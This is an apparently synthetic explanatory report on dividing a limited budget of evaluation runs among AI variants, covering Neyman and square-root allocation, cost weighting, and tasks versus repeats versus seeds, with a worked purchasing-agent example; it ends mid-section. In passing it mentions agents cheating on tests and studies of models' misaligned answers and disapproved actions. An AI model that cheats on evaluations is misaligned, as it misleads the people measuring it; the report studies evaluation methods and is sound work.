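# Allocating a fixed budget of test runs across variants of an AI system

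## What it takes to compare AI variants with a fixed number of test runs

Developers usually have several versions of an AI system, with different training data, instructions or safety checks. To learn whether a change helped and by how much, they run each version on a set of tasks and compare the results. Each run takes time and money, and two runs of the same version can end very differently, so a team on a limited budget has to decide how many runs each version gets. Simulation researchers have studied this kind of allocation since the 1990s, when engineers wanted to compare factory designs using slow computer models. Their best-known method, optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), divides the runs to maximise the chance of picking the best system.

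In this report, a *variant* is one version of the system under test, defined by a deliberate change in its training or deployment. The *baseline* is the variant the team compares the others against. A *run* is one complete execution of a variant on one task, and it yields one outcome. An *allocation* is the number or share of runs each variant gets.

### What makes a variant

Some variants are models trained in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models after further training on thirteen datasets, including one of insecure code, and reports how much each undesirable behaviour changed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares the rates of misaligned answers from models given different synthetic text partway through training, such as stories about well-behaved AIs.

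Other variants share one model and differ in deployment. A developer can change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user request. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied twelve features of a model's instructions and surroundings, such as whether the prompt gave the model a goal of its own, and measured the effect on actions that humans would disapprove of. A developer can also add a safeguard, such as a filter that holds back suspicious payments, or change the software around the model. An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly reads the current state, chooses an action and sees the result. The program that runs this loop is often called a harness. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied five parts of one agent's configuration, including its time limit and the information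 it received at the start, and tested every combination.

The word "deliberate" in the definition excludes changes made by the company hosting a model, which can alter the build or the routing behind it at any time, even in the middle of a test. These changes add noise to the experiment, but they don't create variants because the testers didn't choose them and can't compare them with anything.

### Why identical runs end differently

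A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory two runs should match exactly.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found clear differences between runs even at temperature 0. The hardware rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how it groups requests and splits up the work, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Tools add more variation, since a command may return its result sooner in one run than in another. An agent also reads everything it has already written, so an early difference affects every later step. Bjarnason and colleagues saw runs diverge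 within the first few percent of their tokens and end up with quite different strategies for the same task.

Results can vary so much between runs of the same variant that they obscure the differences between variants. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports one set of coding experiments in which repeated runs of a single agent differed more than the agents' averages did. The result of one run is therefore best treated as one draw from a wide range of possible results, and it takes many runs to get a usable picture of a variant.

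### Why long agent runs are expensive

Agents are expensive to run because they work in a loop, and the model rereads the whole history at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model reads about 2.5 million tokens over the run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents on coding tasks used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code, and that this rereading accounted for most of the cost, even with the discounts providers give on text the model has recently processed.

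Prices per run vary widely. In *Video2World* (2026), where agents build interactive simulations from videos, an attempt averages about $5 in model fees, so 1,000 runs would cost about $5,000. In *FutureSim* (2026), where agents forecast real events over a long replay of the news, a run cost about $50 with one model and $150 with another, so 1,000 runs would cost between $50,000 and $150,000. One run in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test in which agents rebuild entire programs, cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

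Testing requires time and staff as well as fees. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation organisation makes about 1,000 runs to test one model. These runs should take a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

Repeating test runs multiplies their cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a public leaderboard that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering each combination of model and benchmark once. Eight repeats would have raised the cost to about $320,000. Research teams already limit their repeats for this reason. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) repeated all its baseline settings but only nine of the others, chosen partly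 because they were cheap to repeat, since three passes over every combination of benchmark, agent and method would have cost about $7,500. *HGM-Dual* (2026) likewise saved its largest test budgets for the variants its researchers cared about most. These teams made sensible allocations by judgement, but a team can do better with some arithmetic.

### The statistics of a comparison

Every variant has a true *mean*, the average outcome it would show over an unlimited number of runs. Nobody can observe this mean, so a team estimates it with the average of the runs it has done.

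The more the outcomes of single runs scatter, the further off the estimate is likely to be. The *variance* measures this scatter as the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean. Its units are awkward (squared dollars, if the outcome is in dollars), so people usually quote its square root, the *standard deviation* (SD). If outcomes follow a bell curve, about 95% of runs land within two SDs of the mean.

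The *standard error* is the corresponding figure for an average of runs. It describes how much the average itself would scatter if the team repeated the whole experiment many times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for tests of language models. For *n* independent runs,

standard error = SD / √*n*

Because of the square root, precision gets more expensive as it improves. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

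A *95% confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range:

95% interval = observed average ± 1.96 × standard error

If many teams repeated the same experiment and each computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. The formula assumes a fairly large number of runs and a finite variance.

What a team usually wants, though, is the difference between two variants. When their runs are independent, the squared standard errors add:

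standard error of (B − A) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

The difference is always less certain than either average alone, since an unlucky set of runs on either side can distort it.

### A five-variant example

Imagine a team whose AI agent buys supplies for small businesses. The outcome of a run is its net value in dollars, which is what the agent saved the customer minus the cost of its mistakes and of the run itself. Money is a realistic scale for such a test. On Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the score is an agent's bank balance after managing a simulated vending machine for a year, averaged over five runs. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several other benchmarks that score agents on the economic result of running a business.

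The team has five variants and a budget of 1,000 runs. Each run costs the same and uses a new task drawn at random from one large pool. A is the current agent, which serves as the baseline. B has extra training data. C has a system prompt with instructions to bargain harder. D has a safeguard that blocks unusual purchases, which prevents the worst mistakes but also some of the best deals. E has new agent software that lets it work longer and place bigger orders.

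The simplest plan is *equal allocation*, which gives every variant the same number of runs, here 200. The table shows the true values, which the team would not know, and the precision this plan achieves.

| Variant | True mean ($) | SD ($) | True difference from A ($) | Standard error of the difference ($) | 95% interval extends by ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 60 | 20 | – | – | – |
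| B (training data) | 62 | 20 | +2 | 2.00 | ± 3.92 |
| C (system prompt) | 66 | 30 | +6 | 2.55 | ± 5.00 |
| D (safeguard) | 58 | 10 | −2 | 1.58 | ± 3.10 |
| E (agent software) | 63 | 40 | +3 | 3.16 | ± 6.20 |

A's variance is 20² = 400, and dividing by 200 runs gives a squared standard error of 2. C's variance is 30² = 900, which gives 4.5. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, √6.5 = 2.55. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 5.00, so if the observed averages equaled the true means, the interval for C's advantage over A would run from $1 to $11.

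That interval excludes zero, so the team could say with some confidence that C beats A. It could not say the same of any other change. B really is $2 better than the baseline, but that difference is only a tenth of the SD, and an interval of ± $3.92 around it includes zero. Shrinking the interval to ± $2 would take about 770 runs each for A and B, so this one comparison would exceed the entire budget of 1,000 runs.

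Equal allocation needs no prior knowledge of the variants and is easy to plan and explain. It is also common in practice. For example, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each pairing of agent and model 52 runs in their main study, and *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) includes a budget of 100 runs per session, with about 25 per approach.

But it gives D as many runs as E, even though D's runs nearly all land between $38 and $78 while E's range from losses of $17 to gains of $143. If the team moved 100 runs from D to E, the standard error of E's difference from A would fall from 3.16 to 2.71, while D's would rise only from 1.58 to 1.73.

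### The interval-width rule

The most natural way to allocate runs is the *interval-width rule*, which assigns the next runs to the variant or comparison with the widest estimated confidence interval. A team starts with a small batch of equal size for each variant and computes the intervals. It then adds runs where the interval is widest, recomputes the intervals, and repeats until the budget is used up.

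Suppose the team begins with 20 runs of each variant and estimates every SD correctly. E's average has the widest interval, so E gets the next runs. After about 16 more, its interval is as narrow as C's, and the two then share the new runs. A and B get no more runs until the intervals for both C and E are as narrow as theirs, and D is the last to get more. The procedure uses numbers that the team would compute anyway. It doesn't take into account which variant is ahead, so a lucky early average does not by itself lead to more runs.

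Much of the rule's appeal depends on the assumption that a team can learn the variances from a few runs. The procedure relies on estimated SDs, and an error in one sends runs to the wrong variants. The assumption is reasonable for bell-shaped outcomes, where twenty runs typically give an SD within about 16% of the truth. That would put E's estimate between $34 and $46, far from D's and usually above C's. The assumption is much less reasonable for heavy-tailed outcomes, where a few extreme runs can dominate the average, because twenty runs may include no extreme ones and so greatly understate the true spread.

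The rule's appeal also depends on treating the variants as independent, so that a wide interval for a variant means a wide interval for its difference from the baseline. Teams often deliberately make the results correlated by testing all variants on the same tasks. A hard task then lowers the scores of several variants at once, and part of the scatter cancels when the team subtracts one result from another. Suppose that in the example, with 200 runs each, A's and E's outcomes had a correlation of 0.5 while A's and C's had none. The standard error of E's difference from A would drop from 3.16 to 2.45, below C's 2.55. C's difference from the baseline would then have the widest interval, although E's own interval would still be the widest of the five.

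## Matching the allocation to the comparisons wanted

The interval-width rule sends runs to the widest interval, so the allocation depends on whether the team draws intervals around its five averages or around the four differences from the baseline. It also depends on the team's goal. A team that only wants to know how much the safeguard reduces performance should give no runs to B, C or E, but a team that has to report on all four changes needs runs on every variant. The team therefore has to decide which numbers it needs, and how much an error in each one matters, before it can choose the best allocation.

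The calculations in this section assume that the team knows every SD and that all runs are independent. Neither assumption is realistic, but the results show the most a good allocation could achieve.

### Equally precise averages

Suppose the team wants the average outcome of every variant and judges a plan by its least precise average. A variant with standard deviation σ and *n* runs has a squared standard error of σ²/*n*. If this figure is higher for one variant than for the rest, the team can improve the plan by moving runs to that variant from a more precise one. At the best allocation there is nothing left to move, so σ²/*n* is the same for all variants, and runs are proportional to variance:

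runs for a variant = total runs × its variance / sum of all variances

In *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015) use this allocation as the ideal for an online poll about several new products, where products that divide opinion need more respondents. In *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation*, Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2026) point out that the goal amounts to making the widest confidence interval as narrow as possible. The interval-width rule, applied to averages, does this one batch at a time and reaches the same allocation if the SDs are known.

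In the example the variances are 400, 400, 900, 100 and 1,600, which add up to 3,400. A and B get 118 runs each, C gets 265, D gets 29 and E gets 471 (the total is 1,001 because of rounding). Every average then has a standard error of 1.84, whereas E's was 2.83 under equal allocation.

The interval-width rule, which allocates runs in proportion to variance, is a good plan for five separate averages but can be poor for estimating differences. With two variants and *N* runs, it gives the difference a variance of 2(σ₁² + σ₂²)/*N*, the same as an equal split. The equal split puts too few runs on the noisier variant and the interval-width rule puts too many, and both errors raise the variance by the same amount.

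### One difference

To find the best split for a difference, the team has to minimise

σ₁²/*n*₁ + σ₂²/*n*₂, subject to *n*₁ + *n*₂ = *N*

The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that acts as a price per run. The team adds λ(*n*₁ + *n*₂ − *N*) to the quantity it wants to minimise and sets the derivative with respect to each *n* to zero:

−σ₁²/*n*₁² + λ = 0 and −σ₂²/*n*₂² + λ = 0

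So σ²/*n*² must be the same for both variants. This quantity is roughly how much one more run would reduce the variance of the estimate, and if it were higher for one variant, the next run would help more there. Taking square roots gives *n*₁/*n*₂ = σ₁/σ₂, so the number of runs should be proportional to a variant's standard deviation, not its variance.

This is *Neyman allocation*. *Sigmoid-FTRL* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. In surveys, a pollster uses the formula to decide how many people to interview in each section of a population, multiplying each section's SD by its size. The results are rarely whole numbers, and rounding them to the nearest integer can miss the optimum (*Optimal sampling for design-based estimators of regression models*, 2021), though the loss is negligible with hundreds of runs per variant.

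The same derivation works for any goal that is a sum of terms *a*/*n*, one for each variant. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on human checks of automated evaluations, shows that the best number of runs for each variant is proportional to √*a*. It also shows that minimising the variance of an overall accuracy estimate means giving each group of items checks in proportion to its size times its SD, whereas getting the tightest error bound that holds for any SDs means allocating checks by size alone.

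Suppose the purchasing team only wants to know whether the safeguard in D lowers the agent's value. A's SD is twice D's, so A gets 667 runs and D gets 333. The difference then has a variance of (20 + 10)²/1,000 = 0.9 and a standard error of 0.95. The interval is ± $1.86, narrow enough to distinguish the true difference of −$2 from zero. With 200 runs per variant, it was ± $3.10. Almost all of this improvement comes from dropping the other three variants, since 500 runs each for A and D would already give ± $1.96. The choice of which comparisons to drop can therefore matter far more than how the runs are split among the rest.

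### Several differences from one baseline

If the team wants all four differences, A has a special role because its error enters every one of them. The four variances add up to

4σ²(A)/*n*(A) + σ²(B)/*n*(B) + σ²(C)/*n*(C) + σ²(D)/*n*(D) + σ²(E)/*n*(E)

By the √*a* result, B to E should get runs in proportion to their SDs, and the baseline, A, in proportion to √4 = 2 times its SD. With *K* comparisons the factor is √*K*. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) gives the formula for any set of SDs. If the SDs are all equal, A gets a third of the runs and B to E get a sixth each.

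Dunnett (1955), in *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*, noted that several people had already pointed out this square-root rule. The best ratio changes if an experimenter wants, say, 95% confidence that all the intervals are right at once. Extra runs on the baseline make each interval narrower, but they also make the errors in the different comparisons less correlated, which slightly lowers the chance that all the intervals are right. Dunnett calculated that the best ratio is only a little below √*K* when the joint confidence is about 95% or higher, but considerably lower when it is about 75%. *Unequal sample sizes according to the square-root allocation rule*, by Neuhäuser, Mackowiak and Ruxton, recommends the rule for experiments such as testing several chemicals on fungal colonies against one untreated group.

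In the example, the weights are 40 for A (twice its SD), 20 for B, 30 for C, 10 for D and 40 for E. The variants therefore get 286, 143, 214, 71 and 286 runs, respectively. The total variance of the four differences falls from 23.0 under equal allocation to 19.6. A gets as many runs as E, although A's SD is half of E's.

One comparison can still be imprecise even when the total is low. E's difference from A has a standard error of 2.65 under this plan, while D's has 1.67. If the team needs a useful estimate for every change, it may prefer to make the widest of the four intervals as narrow as possible.

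The solution combines the two earlier arguments. At the best allocation all four differences must be equally precise, because otherwise the team could take runs from the variant in a precise comparison and use them elsewhere. All four contain the same error from A, so the averages of B to E must be equally precise too, which means that these variants divide their runs in proportion to variance. Their variances add up to 3,000. If they have *m* runs between them, each has a squared standard error of 3,000/*m*, and every difference has a variance of

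400/*n*(A) + 3,000/*m*

This problem has the same form as estimating a single difference between a variant with an SD of 20 and one with an SD of √3,000 = 54.8. Neyman allocation gives A a share of 20/(20 + 54.8), or about 267 of the 1,000 runs. The other four variants get 98, 220, 24 and 391 runs. The largest standard error falls from 3.16 to 2.36.

The table compares the plans by three standards, and each of the calculated plans is best by the standard it was built for.

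| Plan | Runs for A, B, C, D, E | Largest standard error of an average ($) | Total variance of differences from A | Largest standard error of a difference from A ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 2.83 | 23.0 | 3.16 |
| Equally precise averages | 118, 118, 265, 29, 471 | **1.84** | 27.2 | 2.61 |
| Lowest total variance of differences | 286, 143, 214, 71, 286 | 2.37 | **19.6** | 2.65 |
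| Narrowest widest difference | 267, 98, 220, 24, 391 | 2.02 | 22.4 | **2.36** |

Allocating runs so that the averages are equally precise gives a higher total variance than equal allocation, because it leaves A with only 118 runs and A's error counts four times in the total. Under all of these plans, as under equal allocation, C's advantage is the only difference we could expect to detect.

When the interval-width rule is applied to differences, the baseline's share of the runs has to be calculated separately, because the widest interval shows which comparison needs more runs but not whether they should go to the baseline or to the other variant. Suppose the team starts with 20 runs of each variant and then always adds runs to the non-baseline variant in the widest comparison. The baseline, A, stays at 20 runs, and its squared standard error stays at 400/20 = 20. After 1,000 runs, every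 difference would have a standard error of about 4.80, much worse than the 3.16 that equal allocation gives in the worst case.

Other goals need only small changes to the weights. If one difference matters four times as much as the others, the team multiplies that difference's variance by four in the sum, which doubles the weight of the variant concerned and also raises the baseline's. If every pair of variants matters equally, runs are proportional to SD, which gives 167, 167, 250, 83 and 333 in the example. Clinical researchers who mainly want comparisons with a control but also care how the treatments differ from each other sometimes make the control group larger than the rest but smaller than the square-root rule implies.

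When the goal is to pick the best variant, the right allocation depends on the means as well as the variances. Chen, He and Yücesan (2003), in *Better-Than-Optimal Simulation Run Allocation?*, simulated a choice between three designs with 100 runs. Equal allocation found the best design 74.0% of the time, allocation in proportion to variance 76.1%, and OCBA, which also uses the estimated means, 88.6%.

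### When some runs cost more

So far every run has cost the same. When some variants cost more per run than others, the limit is on money instead of the number of runs. If a run of a variant costs *c*, the Lagrange condition becomes σ²/*n*² = λ*c*, so runs are proportional to

SD / √cost

An extra dollar now reduces the variance by the same amount wherever the team spends it. Chick, Li and Hong (2026) state this rule for two alternatives in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*. With a baseline, the factor √*K* still applies.

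Because of the square root, a higher price reduces the number of runs less than proportionally. In the forecasting benchmark mentioned earlier, a run cost about $50 with one model and $150 with another. If their outcomes varied equally, the more expensive model should get 58% as many runs as the other, and about 63% of the money spent on the two.

Suppose that each run of E uses four units of the budget, each run of the other variants uses one, and the team has 1,000 units. The total variance of the differences from A is lowest, at 32.4, with 222 runs of A, 111 of B, 167 of C, 56 of D and 111 of E. Running every variant 125 times would give 36.8, and using 200 units on each would give 47.0, since E would then have only 50 runs.

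When the goal is to narrow the widest interval around an average, all the averages still have to be equally precise, so each variant's number of runs stays proportional to its variance, whatever its runs cost. In this example E would take 78% of the budget. A team that uses this rule with one noisy and expensive variant should expect to spend most of its money on that variant, and should ask whether it needs that average to be as precise as the rest.

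### How much there is to gain

For a single difference, the improvement over an equal split depends only on the ratio of the two SDs. Dividing the variance under Neyman allocation by the variance under equal allocation gives

(σ₁ + σ₂)² / (2(σ₁² + σ₂²))

The ratio is 0.96 for SDs of 20 and 30, so the team could match the precision of an equal split with 4% fewer runs. For SDs of 10 and 40 it is 0.74, which means about a quarter fewer runs. The ratio never falls below 0.5 and approaches that limit only when one variant hardly varies.

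Unequal allocation usually saves even less when tests are scored as pass or fail. With a pass rate *p*, the SD of a single outcome is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and still 0.4 at 20% or 80%. For two variants with pass rates of 50% and 90%, the variance of the estimated difference under the best allocation is 0.94 times the variance under an equal split. The saving is substantial only when one variant almost always passes or almost always fails. At 50% and 99%, the ratio is 0.69.

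Unequal splits can gain less in real experiments than in these examples. Yamin calculated the ideal split for seven outcomes from three published field experiments, on subjects such as deworming and job applications. The ideal share for the treated group was always between 46% and 55%, and an equal split raised the variance by at most 0.84%. In a design with four treatments and one control, where the control already had the larger share set by the square-root rule, ignoring the differences in SD raised the variance by 1.76%. These were experiments on people, whose outcomes varied about as much with the treatment as without it. Changes to an AI agent can alter the spread much more, especially if they let it place bigger orders or prevent its worst mistakes.

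Unequal allocation also helps more when there are more comparisons. When all SDs are equal, the square-root rule lowers the total variance by 10% with four comparisons and by 20% with nine. In the purchasing example, most of the gain comes from accounting for the differences in SD. If the team doubled A's share but ignored those differences, the total variance would fall only from 23.0 to 22.8, compared with 19.6 for the full rule. The gain is larger if the team cares about the least precise comparison, whose variance falls by 44%, from 10.0 to 5.6. Equal allocation would need almost 1,800 runs to match that.

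The cost of a wrong split is small near the optimum and grows quickly towards the extremes. If one of two variants gets a share *p* of the runs and its ideal share is *p**, the variance exceeds the minimum by a fraction of

(*p* − *p**)² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

For comparing A and D, the ideal share for A is two thirds of their runs. Giving A 60% raises the variance by about 2%, an equal split raises it by 11%, and giving A 95% raises it by 169% because D then has hardly any runs. A team that knows its SDs roughly can therefore get most of the benefit if it avoids extreme splits. *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* (2023) shows that for a team that knows nothing about its SDs, an equal split gives the smallest worst-case variance relative to the Neyman optimum. How far to trust SDs estimated from a pilot, a first batch of runs, is a separate problem.

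### Whether the budget should be fixed at all

The number of runs has been fixed at 1,000 throughout, but a team could instead choose it based on the precision it needs or the money at stake. Chick and colleagues distinguish three formulations in ranking and selection, the branch of simulation research on finding the best of several simulated systems.

In a *fixed-precision* formulation, the experimenter sets an acceptable risk of a wrong choice and finds the cheapest experiment that meets it. In a *fixed-budget* formulation, the experimenter takes the number of runs as given and minimises the expected loss from a wrong choice. In an *economics-of-selection* formulation, the experimenter minimises the sum of the cost of the runs and the expected loss from choosing an inferior system, and this determines both the number of runs and the risk of error.

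The third approach can lead to sample sizes that look far too small by ordinary statistical standards. In one of Chick and colleagues' examples, an experimenter chooses between an option worth exactly 0 and an uncertain one, whose observations have an SD of 100,000 and cost 1 each. Given their assumptions about how good the uncertain option is likely to be, the best fixed sample is 207 observations. If that option were better by 2,000, the experimenter would still reject it about 39% of the time. That is acceptable because the mistake would lose only 2,000, and such noisy observations reveal little about so small a difference. The best sample would be large enough to reduce this risk to 5% only if each observation cost less than about 1/1,030.

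Their method can also be applied to the purchasing agent. Suppose the team must choose between A and E, will use the winner for 100,000 real purchases, and pays $5 per test run. It wants the lowest total cost under the least favourable true difference. With runs divided by Neyman allocation, Chick and colleagues' formula becomes

total runs = (0.085 × purchases × (σ(A) + σ(E)) / cost per run)^(2/3)

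This gives about 2,180 runs, or $10,900 of testing, with a third of the runs on A and two thirds on E. For 10,000 purchases it gives about 470 runs, so ten times as much use justifies only 4.6 times as much testing.

A calculation like this suits a developer who must choose which variant to ship, can express the outcome in money, has a reasonable forecast of how much customers will use the product, and can buy more runs if they are worth it. Chick and colleagues mention the cost of generative AI as a reason to take sampling costs more seriously. In their simulations with five alternatives, the two-stage economic methods performed better relative to a fixed-precision method as observations became more expensive. How these methods compared with a fixed-budget method depended on whether the budget happened to suit the problem, and no method had the lowest total cost in every case.

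Other decisions fit it poorly. If the outcome is how often an agent takes a dangerous action, the team may have no defensible price for an error, and a safety policy may require a set level of confidence whatever the testing costs. That calls for fixed precision. A team with a release date or a reserved block of computing time has a fixed budget. A team that wants to know how much each change helped, for example to decide what to work on next, needs precise estimates of the differences between variants, even those it will never ship.

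## Dividing runs among tasks, repeats and training seeds

The formulas so far divide a variant's variance by its number of runs, which is right only if every run is an independent observation of what the team wants to measure. A team that runs a variant ten times on one task learns a lot about that task but little about others. Even two hundred runs of one trained model show little about what a second training by the same method would produce. A team therefore has to divide each variant's runs among new tasks, repeats of the same task and, for some claims, separately trained models.

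### What counts as an independent observation

Training a model involves random choices, such as the starting values of its weights and the order in which it sees the data. A *training seed* fixes these choices, so repeating the training with another seed gives a different model. The scope of a team's claim determines what the team has to repeat.

| Claim | What the team has to repeat |
|---|---|
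| This model does well on these 200 tasks | Runs on each task |
| This model does well on tasks of this kind | Tasks |
| This training method produces better models | Trainings |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from the model's random answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A team that cares only about a specific set of questions needs to measure only prediction noise. Most teams care about the ability the questions are meant to test, so data noise matters too, and rerunning the same questions can't reduce it.

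In the purchasing example, only B involves a new training. C, D and E use A's model, so the team can test them without training anything, but testing whether C's prompt would also help a retrained model would require more models. To decide whether to ship B's particular model, a developer needs only tasks and runs, but deciding whether to add such data to every future training requires several trainings with the extra data and several without it.

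### Four sources of variance

Suppose a team trains *S* models by the same method with different seeds and runs each of them *R* times on the same *T* tasks. The average of all the outcomes has a variance of

seed variance / *S* + task variance / *T* + seed-by-task variance / (*S* × *T*) + run variance / (*S* × *T* × *R*)

Seed variance measures how much the true means of the trained models differ. Task variance measures how much harder some tasks are than others for all the models. The seed-by-task term covers tasks that are easier for one model than for another, and run variance is the scatter when one model repeats one task. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) takes this formula from generalizability theory, which researchers have long used to study test scores and ratings.

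Each term shrinks only when the count in its denominator grows. Suppose we retrain B with new seeds and the resulting models' true means have an SD of $4, which is a seed variance of 16. Runs of any one of these models still have an SD of $20, or a variance of 400, made up of 250 for tasks, 50 for seed-by-task differences and 100 for run noise. If we train B once and run it once on each of 200 tasks, the variance of its average is 16 + 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 18. Ten times as many tasks would lower it to 16.2, and no number of runs of this one model can bring it below 16.

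The same limit applies to anything else a claim is meant to generalise over. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines how well public benchmarks rank AI models when the scores also depend on the harness. Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences, so 1 is perfect. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models regardless of harness. Each of the nine benchmarks in the main analysis had used only two or three harnesses, and even infinitely many extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

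### New tasks before repeats

For a claim about one model on a broad pool of tasks, the seed term drops out and the team only has to choose between new tasks and repeats. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, show that new tasks are always better while they last. With *n* tasks, *R* runs on each and a budget of *N* = *n* × *R* runs, the variance is

between-task variance / *n* + within-task variance / *N*

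The first term is smallest when every run uses a new task, and the second is the same however the team divides the budget. For a single model of B, the between-task variance is 250 + 50 = 300 and the within-task variance is 100. One run on each of 200 tasks gives a standard error of 1.41, compared with 2.55 for four runs on each of 50 tasks and 3.94 for ten runs on each of 20.

How much a team loses by repeating tasks depends on the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks, which is 0.75 in this example. Mustahsan and colleagues measured it with 64 runs per question for most of their agents. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, it ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on an easier one. When the correlation is low, an agent often succeeds on some runs of a task and fails on others,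 so a repeat is almost as useful as a new task.

Agents are often this inconsistent. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, 42% of the configurations finished a task in some repeated runs but not in others, ranging from 18% to 72% depending on the task.

Many teams use a fixed benchmark and can't draw new tasks, so they can add runs only by repeating the tasks they have. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much repeats help on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for 60,000 runs in all. A *sweep* is one run on each of the 500 problems. The best and worst scores among a combination's ten sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the SD between sweeps was typically 1.5 points.

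From this SD they calculated how many sweeps each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

sweeps per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD / difference)²

Each sweep contains 500 runs. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 sweeps (4,500 runs) per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 sweeps (18,000 runs) per agent.

These figures apply only to these 500 problems. One combination solved 34.4% of them, with an SD of 1.5 points between sweeps. At that success rate, a single sweep of 500 new problems would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. Variances add, so if run noise contributes 1.5 points, the choice of problems contributes √(2.1² − 1.5²), also about 1.5 points. Rerunning the same problems can't reduce the error from the choice of problems, although some of it cancels in a comparison of two agents on the same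 problems.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka instead did many runs on a single task. Their agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and were scored on how well the program ranked late flights above punctual ones. Scores from runs of the same agent and model had a typical SD of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 range of the six agent-model pairings' averages. As a result, comparing two agents on the same model with three runs each put the worse agent ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the largest difference between agents would take about 39 runs of each agent on one model and 113 on another. Even then, the result would hold only for this task, and a different task could reverse the order.

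### Why one run per task cannot certify a score

On a fixed benchmark, repeats also show how precise a score is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider an evaluator who plans several runs of every task and wants the average success rate over all of them, but can carry out only some. One randomly chosen run per task gives an unbiased estimate. The estimate is exactly right if all the planned runs of each task would end the same way, but the evaluator can't tell whether they would from a single run of each.

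One random run per task can't distinguish between the following two benchmarks, each with four planned runs per task. On the first, a coin flip decided whether each task succeeds all four times or fails all four times. On the second, every task succeeds exactly twice. The sampled runs look like a series of coin flips in both cases. If 52% of them succeed, the full score is 52% on the first benchmark and 50% on the second. An interval that is valid for both has to be wide enough to include both scores, even though the estimate is exactly right on the first. Cheng and colleagues prove that for some benchmark on which all runs of the same task agree, the average width can't be less than about 0.3/√*M*, where *M* is the number of tasks, or about one percentage point for 880 tasks.

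The remedy is to run a random selection of tasks a second time and count how often the two runs disagree. If they rarely do, the runs that the evaluator skipped can't have changed the score much, and a narrower interval is justified. With *t* repeated tasks, the best possible width is proportional to

1 / √(*M* × (*t* + 1))

This rate is for the worst case among benchmarks whose runs all agree within each task, and choosing later runs based on earlier results cannot improve it. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the width if there are no repeats, but reduces it to a quarter if the evaluator always repeats a fixed share of the tasks.

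Cheng and colleagues tested the method on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems. For each of 16 model configurations, they had five outcomes on each of 880 tasks and a budget of 1,100 outcomes. Their design used one outcome from every task and a second from 220 randomly chosen tasks. They compared this with drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 outcomes at random. Over 1,000 repetitions, their design gave narrower intervals on average in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. This result depended on the count of disagreements, since an interval from the same estimate that ignored the count was typically more than twice as wide.

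The method did much worse on agents. When each planned run consisted of up to two agent attempts, it gave narrower intervals than random sampling in only 6 of 144 conditions. It can also fail on small benchmarks. In constructed cases where runs never disagreed and about a tenth of the tasks had a repeat, a simpler version of the interval was 34% narrower than random sampling's with 512 tasks but 31% wider with 128. Skipping some tasks to allow more repeats widened the intervals in every LiveCodeBench configuration. The evaluator has to choose the repeats before seeing any outcomes, so the method doesn't allow rerunning only the surprising results.

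The purchasing team avoids this problem because each of its runs uses a new task from a large pool. The scatter of single outcomes then includes both the differences between tasks and the run noise, so the usual standard error accounts for both. The team should use its whole test budget on new tasks.

### How many runs per training

To test a claim about a training method, the team has to decide how many models to train and how many times to run each. Survey designers face the same choice in two-stage cluster sampling, where they decide how many villages to visit and how many households to interview in each. The lecture *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) treats this as two decisions, how many clusters to sample and how many elements to take from each.

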